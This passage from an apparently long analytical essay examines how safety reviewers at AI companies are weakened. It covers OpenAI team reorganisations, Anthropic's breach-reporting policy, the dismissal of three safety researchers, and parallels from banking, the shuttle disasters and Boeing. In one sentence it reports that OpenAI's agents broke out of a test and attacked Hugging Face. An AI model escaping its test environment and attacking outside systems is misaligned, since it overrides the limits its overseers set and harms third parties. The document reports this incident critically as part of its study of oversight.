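Two other studies had similar findings. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many of the practitioners described companies that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people in software and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power*. They found that even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, partly because their positions were precarious and partly because of the company's incentives.

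These studies used small samples of volunteers, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. None of the studies measured how often companies punish staff who object. Most of the concerns were about issues such as fairness, privacy or military contracts, not catastrophic accidents. A member of a formal review group at a leading AI developer has more standing than the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, but probably also has more company shares to lose.

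Figures from financial regulation have similar limits. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company. AIWI, which campaigns to better protect whistleblowers at AI companies, also says that 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented involved people who had first reported internally.

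The figures show that the route most people choose first, reporting internally, is also the one that exposes them to retaliation. The second figure doesn't mean that 95% of people who report internally face retaliation. An employer can only punish a report it knows about, so most retaliation is bound to follow internal reports.

### When the company moves the team

A company can weaken its reviewers by cutting their budget, giving them a new boss or splitting up their team, even if it never dismisses or overrules any of them. It may have good reasons for these changes.

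OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than humans. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Transformer noted that OpenAI then shut down the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

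In October 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very powerful AI. The Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, lasted until early 2026. The news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had reassigned its members, and OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Neither team tested models before release, so their closure probably had less effect on review than a change to Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

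In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers the report and the company's reply. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for biological and cyber risks, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. The head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved after about five months to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems. OpenAI had also merged safety back into research in July, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left.

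OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to The Next Web, the two sides agree that the work is now divided by subject, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call this disbanding.

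The reporting line affects these leaders' independence more than the label does. They may be about as independent as before if Jain can decide what they work on and protect them when they object, but not if the heads of research set their priorities and pay. OpenAI's statement didn't specify who has these powers or who reports to whom above Jain.

In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That made the timing of the change look bad, but it doesn't show that the two events were connected. In early August, the company slowed work on its next model because of that model's hacking abilities, so it could evidently still respond to a warning after the change. It didn't say who made that decision.

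### Embedded or separate?

Splitting up a central team can improve review. Reviewers who sit with the engineers learn about a risky design while it is still easy to change, and they understand the system better than someone who reads a report at the end. The Next Web notes that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that many security departments have moved their people into product teams for this reason.

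A separate unit has its own manager and budget, so its members don't depend on the people they criticise for promotion. It can also combine results from different fields. And if something goes wrong, a board or regulator knows whom to ask.

In Tirole's terms, embedding a reviewer in a team makes proof easier to find but gives the team more opportunities to reward the reviewer for hiding it. Companies that are good at finding problems but bad at admitting them should therefore be wary of embedding. It will probably help where the main problem is that reviewers hear about everything too late.

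A company can get some of both by seating reviewers with a product team while a separate head of safety decides their pay, promotions and transfers. However, these reviewers have two bosses, and a product team that sees them as informers may stop talking to them. A board could also insist on hearing management's reasons before it closes or moves a safety team. That would allow sensible reorganisations and discourage those meant to get rid of a team that management finds inconvenient.

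### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Some companies promise to protect staff who report problems. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives staff a process for reporting possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. Staff can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer.

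Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, correcting any confirmed breach, and documenting the report and its findings. It must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it rejected. Including rejected reports is a useful safeguard, since executives can't keep a complaint from the directors simply by deciding that it is unfounded. But Anthropic doesn't specify how much detail the directors get, and they would learn little from a bare count.

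Who receives a report matters because the RSO often shares responsibility for what staff may want to report. Under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and the RSO still decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and how training and release should proceed. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Under the reporting policy that Anthropic published in December 2025, complaints about the RSO went to the company's president, as AIWI noted. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister. She was also a director, so sending a complaint to her would also satisfy the newer rule. Requiring a director from outside management would give an employee more reason to trust the process.

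Anthropic also promises to protect people who report concerns from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which helps keep reports anonymous, because a person who reports a problem is easy to identify if only two people could have known about it. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help staff who aren't sure enough to accuse anybody.

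The process covers only breaches of this one policy. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company has followed every rule cannot report that concern through it. As of December 2025, Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. The company also investigates itself, so unless the board or the law steps in, its promise not to retaliate depends on the same management that might want to retaliate.

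OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. Transformer criticised it for lacking specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) then called the written policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Eight months later, OpenAI's treatment of three of its safety researchers led to a public dispute about how the company applied the policy in practice.

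### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had campaigned inside the company against AI designs that make a model's reasoning harder for humans to read.

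The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate, simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

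OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. Its statement to Financial Express referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

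The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

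Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the access itself wasn't the problem, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear.

Outsiders can't settle this on the published evidence. OpenAI has secrets it is entitled to protect, and employers rarely publish the details of a dismissal. The researchers can't use messages that no longer exist to clear their names. In their letter, they say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. If so, holding such views can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. Two of the three researchers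 say that OpenAI complained specifically about their contact with outside safety groups, so the disagreement may be about what kind of contact OpenAI allowed.

Even Balesni has left room for an innocent explanation, writing that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

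On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve humans' ability to monitor its models, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. They also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

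They had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. But by late October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from the inside. METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

Only the three researchers report that other staff are afraid, and they say they heard it from colleagues. The claim is believable, though, because the remaining staff have to guess what the company punishes. In the illustrative calculation, if a reviewer comes to think that an objection raises the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points instead of five, the expected loss doubles from $150,000 to $300,000. The expected loss rises even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, as long as staff don't know what those grounds were. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how employees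 may deal with auditors. Such rules would put little burden on the company and would also make real breaches easier to prove.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to explain by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared and why that justified firing them. They also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

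## What does the record of banks, spaceflight and aviation show?

AI developers have had safety reviewers for only a few years. Banks have employed risk officers for much longer, and enough banks have got into trouble for economists to compare banks with strong risk offices to banks with weak ones. Disasters in spaceflight and aviation are rarer, but official inquiries have reconstructed several in detail, including what the reviewers knew beforehand.

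### A study of 72 American banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; Journal of Finance, 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether banks with more powerful risk managers suffered smaller disasters. Of the 100 largest bank holding companies in the United States at the end of 2007, they studied the 72 with publicly traded shares. They collected six facts about each bank in each year from company filings for 1994 to 2009.

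| Part of the index | Average across all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 81% of cases |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40% of cases |
| The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% of cases |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% of cases |
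| The risk committee met more often than the average bank's did | 44% of cases |

The study combined the six items into a risk management index, using a statistical method (principal component analysis) to set the weights from how the items vary together rather than by judgment. The index doesn't include whom the risk officer reports to, so it can't show whether reporting to the board is better than reporting to the chief executive. The pay figures are also partly guesswork, because companies only have to disclose pay for their five best-paid executives. The study assumed that any other risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth.

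By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, compared with 40% in 1994. In the later years, the index therefore mostly measures the risk officer's standing and how active and experienced the board's committee was. This makes it more relevant to the leading AI developers, most of which already have reviewers of some kind.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The average bank's shares lost 4.7% on those days. Banks make money by taking risks, so a good risk office should prevent very large losses without necessarily reducing risk in general.

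Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk during the financial crisis, in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better returns for shareholders. Their return on assets was higher by 89% of the average for those two years. But the authors warn against relying on such figures, because the banks may have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

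The evidence is less clear on which bad bets the risk officers stopped. In a 2010 working paper covering 74 banks, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk offices held fewer of the mortgage securities that triggered the crisis. In the later version, that difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted more fully for bank size.

They then followed the banks from 1995 to 2010, using fixed effects to compare each bank with itself in other years. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk in the following year was 13.2% lower. An average bank would lose about 4.1% on its worst days instead of 4.7%. Without the fixed effects, tail risk was only 5.4% lower. Either reduction would be useful, but a bank with a strong risk office could still lose a great deal of money.

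### Did the risk officers make the banks safer?

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more power, in which case the officer might not be the reason for the low risk. Fixed effects deal with part of this problem, because a culture that never changes can't explain why the same bank was safer in some years than in others. But they don't account for changes in culture. After a bad scare, a chief executive might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same month.

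Some of the study's results support the cultural explanation. The banks with the highest tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk offices over the next decade. They also did not strengthen those offices faster than other banks did, though one would expect them to if they had learned from the crisis.

To separate the two explanations, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk offices between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitude to risk shouldn't affect what its peers had done years earlier. The link with lower tail risk remained. However, banks of similar size also face similar regulation and tend to enter similar businesses, so the peers' behaviour might reflect other influences on risk. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changing attitudes to risk couldn't explain the whole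 result, but accepted that they probably explained some of it.

The study also doesn't show that the risk officer alone was responsible for the better results. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better board committee, and higher profits with a better-paid risk officer. In comparisons of each bank with itself over time, neither factor on its own had a statistically significant link to tail risk.

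The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a more direct test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, studied 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. They compared banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them when the law passed. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar apart from the legal requirement.

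Neither comparison produced evidence that the committee or the officer reduced risk, and the first produced weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it. Risk fell sharply after the law passed, so anyone who looked only at the banks that created the new roles, before and after, would probably have credited the roles with the decline.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the law required banks to have a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong the risk function was. The banks that the law forced to act had chosen not to have these roles, so they were the most likely to treat them as a nuisance. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than whether the roles exist. Their working paper is preliminary and covers banks near two size limits, and such a small sample could miss a modest benefit.

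They also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer and attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. This resembles Sagan's worry about overcompensation. They also cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board earned better returns for shareholders in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli's index leaves out who the risk officer reports to, and this finding is some evidence that it matters, though it comes from a single crisis.

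The studies suggest that appointing a risk officer does little on its own. A risk officer with real standing, backed by directors who understand the business, probably reduces the worst losses, perhaps by about a tenth.

### A misplaced sense of security

British politicians who investigated the banks after the crisis were much harsher about layered control. The three lines model divides risk work among business units, risk and compliance staff, and internal auditors. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wrote that this model appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and that much of the system had become box-ticking. It also found that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit "lacked the status to challenge front-line staff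 effectively".

The commission also described an "accountability firewall" between senior executives and misconduct lower down. Executives knew they wouldn't be punished for what they couldn't see, so they had a reason not to look. Those who couldn't claim ignorance argued that everyone had taken part in the decision, so no individual was to blame. A review layer can supply both excuses by keeping bad news from executives and involving more people in every approval.

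Many banks used the model, including some that got into trouble. The commission didn't compare them with banks that didn't use it, so its evidence doesn't show that the model made anything worse. The complaint about status, however, fits the American data, in which only about one risk officer in four was among their bank's five best-paid executives.

In *Three Lines of Defence*, Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) called the model's origins opaque and its effectiveness untested, even though regulators had recommended it and financial firms in many countries used it. They noted the argument that spreading responsibility for risk reduces accountability, and added that outsiders rarely verify firms' controls. Schuett also found no good studies of the model's effect on risk.

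The model has defenders, including FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets. Its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) called the model "a force for good" while listing the many things that can go wrong when firms apply it. FMSB's members use the model, so we would expect it to be sympathetic, but the list makes the document more useful than a simple endorsement.

Smaller studies give some idea of how the lines blur in practice. For *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor interviewed 19 people in financial services, nine from the first line and ten from the second. Some said people in the first line didn't really think of themselves as a line and just got on with their work. According to their article in Enterprise Risk (2020), risk staff placed within the business struggled to stay independent, partly because the second line knew less than the first about what was going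 on.

Risk officers may also be working more closely with the people they check. Mahony reported in 2025 on interviews with 31 chief risk officers in Britain, whose role was changing from enforcing compliance to helping executives with strategy. An officer who helps plan a product will hear about its dangers earlier, but may find it harder to object later.

The Chartered IIA, which represents internal auditors in Britain, says in a briefing for members of parliament that many of the financial firms that regulators fined had failed to act on internal warnings about their weaknesses, sometimes received years earlier. The organisation was lobbying for stronger rules on internal audit, so it had an interest in making this claim. If the claim is right, reviewers at those firms learned about the problems and reported them, but couldn't change the firms' decisions.

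The commission's remedies mostly concerned status and personal responsibility. It wanted a named non-executive director at each bank, usually the chair of the audit committee, to protect the independence of internal audit. Accountancy Age's *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting* reported that a bank would need the non-executive directors' agreement to dismiss or punish its head of internal audit. According to NIESR's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the government also accepted a proposal to assign key responsibilities to named senior people. This makes it harder for an executive to argue that everyone made the decision, but NIESR cautioned that the proposal would work only if the standards and sanctions were good enough.

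### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, one of its regulators, published a review the following month. The bank's chief risk officer had stopped doing the job in April 2022, and the post went unfilled for about eight months. The new officer had been there for about two months when the bank collapsed.

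The review points to a problem that began before the vacancy. The bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, while it still had a risk officer. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. The Federal Reserve judged that the bank had little support for the new assumption.

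A strong risk officer might have challenged that change. But the bank had already tolerated a breached limit for years, so filling the post sooner might not have been enough. The vacancy is better evidence of how little the bank valued the role than of what a risk officer would have achieved.

The regulators knew about many of the weaknesses. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't made it fix known problems quickly enough.

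### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber seals (O-rings) had become too stiff in the cold to close the gap. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate.

Of the reviewers, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew the most about the danger. The evening before the launch, they held a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. The forecast for the morning was far colder than for any previous shuttle flight. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The flight at that temperature had shown the worst leak of hot gas past a seal so far.

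NASA's managers objected strongly to Thiokol's recommendation against launching. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

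The engineers reported to people who wanted to keep the customer happy, but the case they presented was also weak. They couldn't quantify the danger, and one earlier flight had leaked gas past a seal in warm weather. They mostly compared flights with seal damage, which had taken place at a wide range of temperatures. The link between cold and damage is much clearer when the undamaged flights are included. According to the Rogers Commission, only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged seals, but every colder launch did.

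The engineers were probably right about the cold, but they were arguing under an unusual rule. Normally a contractor had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly. Thiokol's vice president of engineering told the commission that this time they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Thiokol couldn't have proved that the seals would work at the forecast temperature if NASA had asked it to.

The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch also never heard that the engineers had objected. Marshall's booster manager considered the question settled at his own level because Thiokol had signed a recommendation to launch. The senior officials received an unqualified approval, so in Williamson's terms, the control loss was total at a single handover.

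NASA had a separate safety staff, but nobody invited them to the teleconference held the night before the Challenger launch. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission found that some safety offices reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, as many people assumed. Engineers and managers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, analysed the damage each time, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, because the group gradually came to accept what it had originally considered a fault.

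Vaughan persuasively explains how careful people approved a faulty joint so many times in the years before the accident. Her account is less convincing as a full explanation of the evening before the launch, when engineers saw the danger and managers overruled them. She recognised that pressure to launch was part of NASA's culture, so her disagreement with the Rogers Commission is partly about emphasis, but it still affects the remedy. A stronger enforcer would help if managers broke the rules. But if they followed rules that had gradually loosened, another reviewer who accepted the same past decisions would probably have approved the launch too.

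### Columbia and the independent technical authority

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. The damage let in hot gas during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the reviewers had come close to discovering the problem.

NASA saw the impact on film the next day and formed a team of engineers to assess it. The team didn't know how bad the damage was, and their software for predicting it was designed for much smaller pieces of debris, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. Engineers asked for pictures by three different routes, and managers turned down or cancelled all three requests.

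The chair of the mission management team, which ran the flight, had asked whether anyone had a mandatory requirement for the pictures and found nobody who did. To show that they needed the pictures, the engineers would already have needed evidence of serious damage, but they wanted the pictures to get that evidence. As with Challenger, they had to prove that the situation was unsafe. One engineer wrote an email warning of grave danger but never sent it to the managers.

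NASA had also become used to foam loss. Its original requirements didn't allow the fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions for which the investigators had pictures. The shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem.

Safety staff attended the important meetings this time, but the board described them as passive. The shuttle programme funded them and was also responsible for the schedule. After Challenger, NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. But that office didn't control the safety staff in the programmes or their budgets, and the programmes still funded their own safety staff.

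The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical engineering authority, which would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A programme manager who wanted to fly despite continued foam loss would need a waiver from people who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

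This power is stronger than a right to be consulted, and it would take effect earlier than a veto on the day of launch. The authority could have refused to treat foam loss as normal years before Columbia's last flight. But it could also have come to accept foam loss if it had approved the waivers one at a time, as the people Vaughan studied did with the seals. The board also admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where managers encourage minority opinions and are expected to examine a proposal more critically themselves if nobody disagrees with it. OpenAI has no comparable stated rule for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

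### Boeing's reviewers and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee published its investigation in September 2020.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated part of this work to employees of the manufacturers. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and the law treated them as representatives of the FAA. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees itself, and they dealt directly with its staff. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing's managers, while a few dozen FAA staff supervised the arrangement.

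In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that several of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the test result, but found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

They also had reasons to keep quiet. Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival aircraft from Airbus. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so drawing attention to new software could have been expensive. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused any particular person to withhold the test result, and some may have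 thought the problem was solved.

Thiokol's engineers objected and were overruled, but Boeing's reviewers mostly seem not to have objected, at least to the regulator. They had a legal right to escalate concerns by a second route, but their careers depended on the company. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and allows penalties for companies that interfere with them.

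Moving every decision to the regulator wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a regulator's reviewers can also report to managers who want the aircraft approved. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical specialists and sided with Boeing, including a dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cables could survive an engine failure.

### Which lessons carry over to AI developers

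The most transferable lesson concerns who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the tester in our example thinks a model that solved 44% of the hacking challenges would solve more than 50% with another week's work. If the executive wants proof before allowing the week, the tester is in the same position as the Columbia engineers. Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's framework puts the burden on the people who want to release it, because staff must show that the safeguards work. The framework requires less evidence that a low score is accurate, although a dangerous model would be easiest to miss when its score is wrongly low. Before relying on a low score, a developer could require the team to show that its testing was thorough.

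Who controls the rules also seems to matter in any industry. Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption when it breached a limit, and NASA kept accepting exceptions to its own requirements. An AI developer can similarly redefine a threshold or, as Anthropic did in 2024, extend a missed deadline. Some of these changes are sensible, but the people who approve them shouldn't be the ones who need them, as could happen with OpenAI's leadership.

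AI developers are at least as exposed to the normalisation of deviance as NASA was. A company that releases a model with a known weakness and sees no disaster will find it easier to release the next one. The absence of harm is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence if the next model is more capable or more people are trying to misuse it. A reviewer could guard against this by comparing each model with the original requirement as well as the last model the company approved.

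The bank studies also show that a job title is a poor sign of power. Outsiders would learn more from whether a developer's head of safety is an executive officer, how their pay compares with the head of research's, and how often the board's committee meets. However, too few companies build the most advanced models for anyone to repeat Ellul and Yerramilli's analysis on them.

Other parts of the comparison don't work as well. Banks lose money often enough for economists to measure which ones are badly run. AI developers have had serious incidents, but no one has a long series of comparable losses from catastrophic misuse that a reviewer could cite as evidence. Even in banking, investors rewarded strong risk offices only during the crisis; Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between the index and share returns in ordinary years. If AI investors behave the same way, a developer shouldn't expect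 good safety review to help its share price until something has gone badly wrong.

A bank's risk officer can also warn the chief executive that regulators will object. AI developers have no close equivalent to bank examiners, who can routinely demand internal documents and order a bank to fix the problems they find. Reviewers at AI developers therefore have less outside support when an executive disagrees with them. Such support can fail, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing, but in both cases the regulators at least had legal powers they could have used sooner.

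The biggest difference between aviation and AI is that aviation has settled safety standards. Engineers design large airliners so that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they largely agree on how to show that a design meets this standard. AI developers write their own thresholds, revise them often, and disagree about how to test for them. An independent technical authority at an AI company would have to develop the requirements as well as enforce them. It would probably need people from the research teams to do so, which would make it less independent.

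Reviewers of a new AI model often have to argue about untried conditions using a few ambiguous results, which makes the shuttle a better comparison than the airliner. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last mission, and its engineers were in the same position. On the night before the launch, the engineers at Thiokol had to argue about the standard of proof as well as the seals. AI reviewers are more likely to prevail if the company has agreed in advance how much doubt is enough to delay a release.

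## What has internal review done in actual release decisions?

Outsiders know at least the outline of eight cases from 2022 to 2026 in which internal review affected a release or should have. In the four older cases, companies skipped the review, rushed it, ran it late or gave more weight to other evidence. In the four from 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held models back. This looks like progress, but companies seldom say in their announcements who made the decision, and it can take years for outsiders to learn that reviewers were overruled.

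### GPT-4 in India, 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review OpenAI's models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had evaluated it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, according to which OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. According to the same summary, OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless different people at OpenAI knew different things.

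The board found out about the test informally, when one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't mentioned it. Another director, Helen Toner, had a further complaint, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

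Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the Indian test took place before the DSB had evaluated the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she was concerned that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. Her testimony supports Toner's account of the Indian test but has no bearing on the three enhancements.

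Microsoft's own statements are better evidence of the test, because the company did not want to admit it. In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. A spokesperson later told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that they had. The test is therefore well established, but the claim about the three enhancements comes mainly from Toner.

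Other evidence from the trial suggests that the Indian test wasn't the only time somebody bypassed the board. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Futurism's *Under Oath*). Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that the lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this was true, and that the expert replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati and the lawyer may have been describing the same event.

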